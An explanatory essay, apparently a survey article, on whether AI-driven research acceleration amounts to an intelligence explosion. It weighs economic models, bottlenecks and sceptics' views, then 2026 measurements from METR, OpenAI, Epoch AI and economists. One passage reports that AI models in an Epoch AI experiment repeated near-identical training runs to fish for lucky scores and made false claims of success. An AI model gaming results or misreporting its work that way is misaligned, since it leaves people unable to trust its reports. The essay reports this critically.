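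Much of this disagreement is about what caused past progress. AI companies added researchers and computing power at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. The distinction matters because copying AI systems that do research doesn't add chips. The more someone credits past progress to chips rather than researchers, the weaker the feedback loop they will find. All the figures also come from years in which people did most of the research.

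A large burst of progress is possible even if p is below 1. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more. A thousandfold increase in researchers would greatly speed up progress for a while, even if each later doubling took longer than the last. Smith similarly writes in his introduction to Naam's article that he expects the AI of 2040 to "look godlike" with or without an explosion.

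### The slowest task

The model treats research as one kind of work, but a project consists of many tasks, and the slowest one limits the pace of the whole project. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that economic growth may likewise depend less on the tasks that machines do well than on essential tasks that are hard to improve.

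Suppose a research project takes ten weeks: six of programming, three of running experiments on shared computers and one of deciding what to try. If AI does the programming ten times as fast, the project takes 4.6 weeks, which is 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI does the programming instantly, the project still takes four weeks, so faster programming alone can't make it more than 2.5 times as fast.

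*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* responds that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if they worked a tenth as fast, so a large increase in their number or speed could also matter a great deal. But this doesn't follow when a project has bottlenecks. If six weeks of a ten-week project are programming, making programming ten times slower would stretch the project to 64 weeks, but making it ten times faster would only make the project 2.2 times as fast.

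A better reply is that the three weeks of experiments could shrink. Researchers run many experiments because thinking takes so much time. If it took almost none, they could plan each experiment more carefully or try it on a smaller model first. If AI also made the decisions and needed only half as many experiments, the project would take a week and a half, which is almost seven times as fast. Economists' estimates of bottlenecks mostly describe work as people organise it now.

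Experiments would still limit progress to some extent. Eth and Davidson consider two constraints: researchers may need rapidly growing computing power to discover better algorithms, and every new system takes time to train. If training takes three months, there can be at most four generations a year, however clever the researchers are. More efficient algorithms would also shorten training, but companies have so far tended to use such savings to train larger models.

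People also disagree about whether AI research is work that AI gets better at quickly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks it is. Earlier in 2026 he had said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he said that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. In the passage that Smith quotes, Patel argues that AI has overtaken people wherever it could practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers. He thinks AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields.

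*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post by researchers sceptical of this view, argues that the tests showing rapid progress cover narrow, checkable tasks, while real research is much messier. In the researchers' own trial, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

Each side is describing a different part of the job. Anyone can check whether a new training method reaches the same result with less computing power, and a large share of past progress came from such methods. There is no similar way to check a decision about which result is worth pursuing. Patel's comparison also leaves out a difference in cost. A computer can check a proof almost for free, but checking an idea about training large models may mean training one, so thousands of rounds of practice would be far more expensive.

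### AI as normal technology

Even if AI research speeds up enormously, AI might not change the rest of society any faster. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of this position. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compared AI with electricity and the internet and predicted that it would transform the economy over decades. They used "normal" to describe a tool that people can keep under control, as opposed to something like a new species, and did not mean that AI was unimportant.

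*AI as Normal Technology* separates invention, product development and adoption, each with its own speed limit. In Narayanan's slides of the same title, large language models are an example of an invention, and an AI program for writing code is the product. Early adopters use it to make simple apps, and full adaptation might mean that everyone has software tailored to them. Factories that used electric motors to turn their old shafts in the 1890s were at the same early-adopter stage.

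Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, applied this argument to self-improving AI. They wrote that many of the limits on what AI systems can do are "external to those systems", so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a better model doesn't make patients in a drug trial recover or relapse sooner. They also noted that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the years to 2026 was very accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, as he later acknowledged. Wise found the same pattern in forecasts made before 1940.

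The essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually, at least at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. That seems right, since both sides expect the early years to look much the same from outside the laboratories. The theory of adoption also applies poorly to AI companies using their own systems for research, which is the step that matters most for an intelligence explosion. A hospital has to buy an AI system, test it and retrain its staff, whereas an AI company needs no outside customer, already employs experts in the system and has strong reasons to reorganise quickly.

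Slow institutions could also make rapid progress more dangerous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. At that rate, the 24 years between the first atomic bomb and the first Moon landing would pass in about two and a half. Governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each new weapon or industry, and legislatures would probably work no faster.

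In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor rejected a fast takeoff and called superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. Their emphasis has since shifted. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write that they take self-improving AI seriously, expect capabilities to keep rising quickly, and are founding a research organisation to measure progress towards it. They still think that people and organisations, rather than the technology, will determine how fast society changes.

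They also criticise people who treat bottlenecks as the end of the discussion. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for instance, the next question is how to speed up the trials. This is sensible, but it weakens the original prediction. If people can remove bottlenecks by working on them, and AI can help, the delays of steam and electricity are a poor guide to how long the same process will take now.

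Their thesis was already hard to test. In 2025 they described its core as "a very weak claim" that most readers share, namely that many steps separate a more capable AI system from its effects on society. Someone who expects an explosion could agree with that but expect the steps to take months. The real dispute is over the prediction that they will take decades.

### Large models as cultural technology

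Another group of sceptics compares AI with the printing press. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, March 2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argue that large models are a new way for people to use information that others have gathered, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and that it is a mistake to think of them as intelligent agents. A language model sums up a vast amount of text, much as a market price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know.

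Shalizi had already counted markets and bureaucracies among the marks of a nineteenth-century singularity. On this view, AI continues the same development. Like a library, it can make people far more productive, but it depends on them for new ideas.

In 2023, Gopnik and her colleagues asked children, adults and AI models how to draw a circle without a compass, offering a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot and a stove. People usually associate the ruler with a compass, but only the teapot works. Children and adults chose the teapot more reliably than the models did. The researchers took this as a sign that the models were good at passing on what people already do and worse at finding something new.

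Later developments have weakened that evidence. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours, with no written solution to summarise. A defender of the cultural view could answer that the agents recombined methods from published mathematics, but human mathematicians do that too. Companies now also train models by having them attempt thousands of problems and learn from the checked results, which can give them skills that appear nowhere in the text they started from. Patel describes this practice, which has no equivalent in printing.

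The comparison is more useful for AI's effects on politics and knowledge. Early readers had to learn which printers to trust, and people now have a similar problem with language models' answers. But calling AI a cultural technology doesn't settle how large its effects will be. In Kremer's model, anything that helps people share ideas can speed up growth for everyone. The comparison counts against an explosion only if new ideas must keep coming from people, and the mathematics results have made that premise much harder to defend.

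### Quiggin's argument from demand

In a 2005 review of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, the Australian economist John Quiggin based his doubts on what people buy. He argued that progress was extremely fast in computing but slow almost everywhere else. His copy of the book had taken six weeks to arrive from the United States, as long as his great-grandfather's books would have taken by steamship, while he could download shelves of other books in minutes.

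In *Singularity draft review*, Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005), asked what happens to the economy as computing gets cheaper. As in Nordhaus's later tests, the answer depends on whether an elasticity is above or below 1. Here it is the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If it is below 1, computers end up doing much the same things as before at almost no cost, and their contribution to growth fades. If it is above 1, computing takes over a growing share of the economy.

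The table shows total spending on computing, relative to the starting level, after the price halves once and after it halves ten times.

| Elasticity | After one halving | After ten halvings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.07 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.41 | 32 |

The economy can keep growing at the familiar rate of about 3% a year only if the elasticity is very close to 1, so Quiggin called this condition a knife-edge. He estimated the true figure at a little above 1. If the elasticity is 1.1 and the price of computing halves every two years, spending on computing takes twenty years to double, so an economy can stay near the knife-edge for decades.

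He took the other possibility seriously because it had already happened in one industry. Technical progress in communications had long been 4% or 5% a year, but it jumped to about 70% around 1990, once engineers could send messages in digital form. A few years of growth like that across the economy would make most economic forecasts worthless, even without a singularity in Kurzweil's sense.

Quiggin also suggested that the elasticity might stay near 1 because some problems, such as weather forecasting, need exponentially more computing for each equal step of improvement. Neil Thompson and colleagues found this pattern in 2022 for chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. As Walsh warned, though, the result depends on the scale used to measure improvement. On the usual chess rating scale, each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so steady gains in rating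 are substantial gains in strength.

Quiggin (2026) reposted the review in October as *The Singularity has been postponed*, with the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". The comparison with fusion does not match the surveys, in which the expected wait has shrunk, but the economic question is still a good one. AI companies can keep spending enormous sums on data centres only if customers or investors pay, so a research loop that could in theory keep accelerating might stall for lack of money.

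The best reply is that past demand for computing was for calculation, storage and communication. Employers could pay for a machine that does a worker's whole job with money they now spend on wages, which make up more than half of national income in most rich countries. The elasticity economists observed before such machines existed may be of little use in predicting what employers will spend on them.

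In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, published at the end of November 2026, Quiggin wrote that AI would grow fast enough to take over the economy if superintelligent agents became a reality. Otherwise it would transform a few fields, such as programming and mathematics, and leave others largely untouched, while investors lost most of the money they had put into data centres. He found the second outcome "a bit more plausible", but added that nobody could tell for sure.

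## Measurements of AI's effect on research and the economy

If an intelligence explosion were under way, AI research would be speeding up, AI would be causing most of the speed-up, and the pace would keep rising. One faster period would not be enough evidence, because hyperbolic growth means a doubling time that keeps falling. Accelerating change across society should also be visible outside the laboratories, above all in output per hour. By late 2026, researchers had measured large changes in the laboratories and small ones in the economy.

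### The pace of research at Anthropic

The most thorough study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit that tests AI models, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the design. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

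The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into a single score. The analysis compares how fast scores rose before October 2025 with how fast they have risen since.

| Calculation | Pace relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
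| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR says the figure of 1.4 may be lower either because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

Two years of progress in one year puts Anthropic about a year ahead of its old trend, which is a small jump by the standard of AI Impacts, which ignores jumps of less than ten years. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, does not explain it. It thinks other factors had more influence in late 2025.

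Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI doubles the earlier rate of progress. In August the company published a document stating that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The difference from 2 may matter for the policy, but it is far smaller than the margin of error. In November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from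 future models rather than on what it had observed.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

A doubled pace implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but did not take part in the study. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. A model's ability depends on training compute and on the quality of the algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double.
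2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from the computing power that runs their experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of the work done, so tripling it takes nine times as much work.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help from AI just to keep up the new pace.

Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra estimates four to nine times as much work at the start of the acceleration, and perhaps ten times by now. Anthropic's employees informally estimate about twelve times. Cotra's assumption that AI caused the doubling weakens this agreement as evidence, and so do the limits of staff estimates. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that a staff survey gave little information about risk because of its small sample and its wording, and because people find such questions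 hard to answer accurately.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes that assumption. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. In the model he uses, progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where compute is the computing power available for research. Doubling progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if compute stays the same, but only twice as much if compute doubles too. Once he allows for extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't settle this, since experiments are a separate use of chips. The objection bears directly on an explosion, because the feedback loop adds researchers but not chips.

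In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up came from the same improvement in training that had sped up OpenAI a year earlier. OpenAI's scores on the public index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Anthropic's scores showed no similar change until late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's speed-up, because the assistants of 2024 were too weak. If AI assistants were driving progress, one might expect OpenAI to have sped up a second time, since its researchers use them heavily too.

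That objection is serious, but unreleased models count somewhat against it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could show a single step upwards with no lasting change of pace, but he thinks the line is clearly steeper once the internal models are added. A steeper line could come from a feedback loop or from more chips. Evidence for a feedback loop would be a second rise in pace without a matching rise in chips, which one year of data can't show.

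Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's report is strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Researchers have apparently doubled their pace without running short of computing power, which refutes the most extreme claims about bottlenecks, though a shortage could still come later. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year.

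Davidson also points out that doubting AI's role doesn't remove the case for an explosion. If progress doubled without much help from AI, each unit of research effort must have produced more than expected, and these higher returns would strengthen the feedback loop once AI takes over the work. Whether or not AI caused it, a single speed-up can't determine the exponent in the feedback model, so Cotra's naive extrapolation to superintelligence within a year is one possibility among many.

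### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

One measure at OpenAI has changed far more sharply. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same sample of the company's own code.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely continuations a model chooses among, therefore fell by about 14% a year instead of 2%. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in six months as it did in three and a half years at the old one, which would put the models about three years ahead of trend.

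gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a dull explanation that fits the dates. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it produced a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research arriving at once. On this account the steep line is mostly stored-up progress by human researchers. By AI Impacts' method, catching up like this is no jump at all. The test is whether the loss keeps falling this fast once OpenAI has caught up.

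Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. It does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and learn from the results (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). For example, the OpenAI models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

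In 2026, OpenAI's loss appears to have broken with its trend while two capability indexes did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR suggests that models differ in how well they use longer answers, so a model that predicts text better may not gain as much from reasoning at length. This is only a hypothesis, but the mismatch is a reason not to predict the date of an intelligence explosion from whichever measure is improving fastest.

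Whether the earlier speed-up appears also depends on the test. Epoch AI found that three of four measures began to rise faster around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, which allows a model five attempts at a program and no outside tools, kept rising at its old rate. The tests are also running out of difficult questions, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that progress is becoming harder to measure.

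### What AI can do in a laboratory without help

Test scores are an indirect guide to research, so OpenAI also estimated how often its AI agents finish the research tasks its staff give them. The estimates come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time the task would take a person | Finished without help, March 2026 | Finished without help, October 2026 |
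|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates vary widely by type of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for customers.

These are real tasks, which is an advantage over most tests, but researchers choose which ones to give the agents. If they learned between March and October which tasks the agents do badly and stopped assigning those, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved. If they began assigning harder tasks, the table understates the improvement.

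Artificial labour is also not yet close to free. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day.

Epoch AI set a harder task and got much worse results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a way to train a language model that beat a strong existing method. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. A recent paper by human researchers had already introduced a successful method, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes, but neither AI had seen it.

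On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and correcting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that probably knew the human paper still fell short of its result, so the difficulty lay in carrying out an idea as well as finding one.

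The experiment covers only one invention. The comparison is also harsh, because Epoch AI chose a paper that had succeeded, while many human projects fail and go unpublished. A fairer standard would be how often human teams with the same time and budget find something as good. The false claims of success are a problem under any standard, because someone has to check every result.

The failure in the Epoch experiment is compatible with METR's estimate. AI can make researchers many times faster at well-defined work while the researchers decide what to try and judge the results. The Epoch experiment had AI work without people, as Good's intelligence explosion requires.

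### Mathematics as a candidate for a sudden jump

In autumn 2026 mathematics changed faster than AI research did. In September OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. In October its models proved the local smoothing conjecture. OpenAI explained in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that this also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. A proof of half of another Millennium Prize Problem, on the quantum Yang–Mills theory of particle physics, also appeared in October. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

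OpenAI's model made progress on many less famous problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026) that the papers solved or advanced 372 problems, and that the three were withdrawn because of a sign error. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) says the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made progress on about 9% of them.

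Showing that this is a discontinuity requires comparing it with an earlier trend. The Millennium Prize Problems are a convenient list because the Clay Mathematics Institute chose all seven in 2000, long before anyone knew which ones AI could solve. Mathematicians solved one in the next twenty-six years. Two more full solutions in three months amount to about fifty years of progress at that rate.

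That would be a substantial jump by AI Impacts' measure, but a rate based on a single success is extremely uncertain. With the usual margin of error for such a small count, two solutions could represent anywhere from nine to about two thousand years of progress. A longer list would give a much better estimate. For the 4,000 problems, we don't know how many of them people used to solve each year. The 372 results would represent about nine years of work if that number was 40, and almost a century if it was four.

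Those figures would show a jump in mathematical output. Testing whether AI's ability also jumped would require giving the same problems to older models. If the best model solved 1% of them in early 2025, 3% a year later and 9% in October 2026, progress would have been fairly steady, and the surprise would have come from AI reaching the level that open problems require, as happened when chess programs passed the world champion. A rise from near zero to 9% between two consecutive models would be a real break in progress. There is some evidence of steady progress, since results on one set of very hard mathematics problems were almost exactly what forecasters expected for 2025.

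Progress looks sudden in calendar time partly because of the amount of computing used. About 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, or 880,000 agent-hours. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to work that long. Records of the cost of each proof, for old and new models, would show how much of the progress came from cleverer systems and how much from running more of them.

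Human work also contributed more to these results than their dates suggest. The expert committee accepted the Yang–Mills result but objected, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026), that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier research behind it. Some of these sudden results therefore drew on decades of preparation, just as New York and Liverpool already had ships and experienced merchants when the cable arrived.

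### Why the economy has hardly moved

The effects on national output are much smaller. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had so far raised American output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. The investment is among the largest in the country's peacetime history, but most of the money goes on imports, which add to other countries' output. Spending $100 on a data centre, including $70 on foreign equipment, directly adds only $30 to American output.

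This spending is also not evidence that AI makes anyone more productive, because building a data centre adds to output even if nobody ever uses it. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

A made-up example shows how a powerful technology can have so little effect. Suppose AI can help with tasks that make up 10% of all costs in the economy, businesses use it for a fifth of those tasks, and it cuts their cost by a quarter. The total saving is

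0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.005

or half of 1%. Spread over three years, this adds less than 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which ordinary ups and downs can easily hide. If AI could help with half of all costs and businesses used it wherever it helped, the same formula would give 12.5%.

Faster AI research can raise the first and last of the three numbers. The middle one depends on how quickly businesses reorganise, and reorganising around the electric motor took decades. It also depends on whether the models do the job well enough in practice, which high test scores don't guarantee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index.

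National statistics would miss some of the change in research. Some results, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, have no price, and statisticians value most companies' research at what it costs. If Anthropic got twice as much progress from the same budget, measured output would not change until the better models earned more money or saved money elsewhere.

One would therefore expect small economic effects both in the early years of an intelligence explosion and if AI were just another general-purpose technology. Furman's estimate is good evidence that the American economy has not entered a singularity, but it is poor evidence about what is happening in the laboratories.

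### Altman's claim and two forecasts

Altman claimed in July that the singularity had begun, using the word to mean ever faster progress. Based on these measurements, his claim is reasonable for AI research and mathematics, but not yet for the wider economy. Jackson's stricter definition requires AI to set its own goals.

By that standard, a September post from Altman's own company, OpenAI, is evidence against him. The post, also titled *Research acceleration*, reported that OpenAI had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. But it added that people "still set our research priorities" and decide which ideas to pursue. OpenAI also expected overall progress to rise less than its measures of coding and experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as a system that designs and develops its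 own successor without human help, and concludes "We are not there yet".

However, a feedback loop can begin before machines reach that point. If AI already supplies most of the effective labour in a laboratory, better AI speeds up research even while people choose the direction. METR's report suggests a partial loop of this kind. Most importantly, the redacted evidence might have shown how strong this loop is.

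People who follow the same developments closely draw very different conclusions. In November Patel forecast that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. He had changed his mind in large part because of the speed of progress in mathematics. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

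The two dates are closer than they seem, because automating all work is a larger task than matching experts. Erdil's 20% is also a high probability for an event that would change so much. The remaining disagreement is about how far the results in mathematics will carry over to fields such as medicine, where answers take years to check. Patel's date requires AI either to become expert in such fields without the rapid practice it had in mathematics or to find a way to get that practice. Longer forecasts like Erdil's are easier to defend if each field needs its own slow experience.
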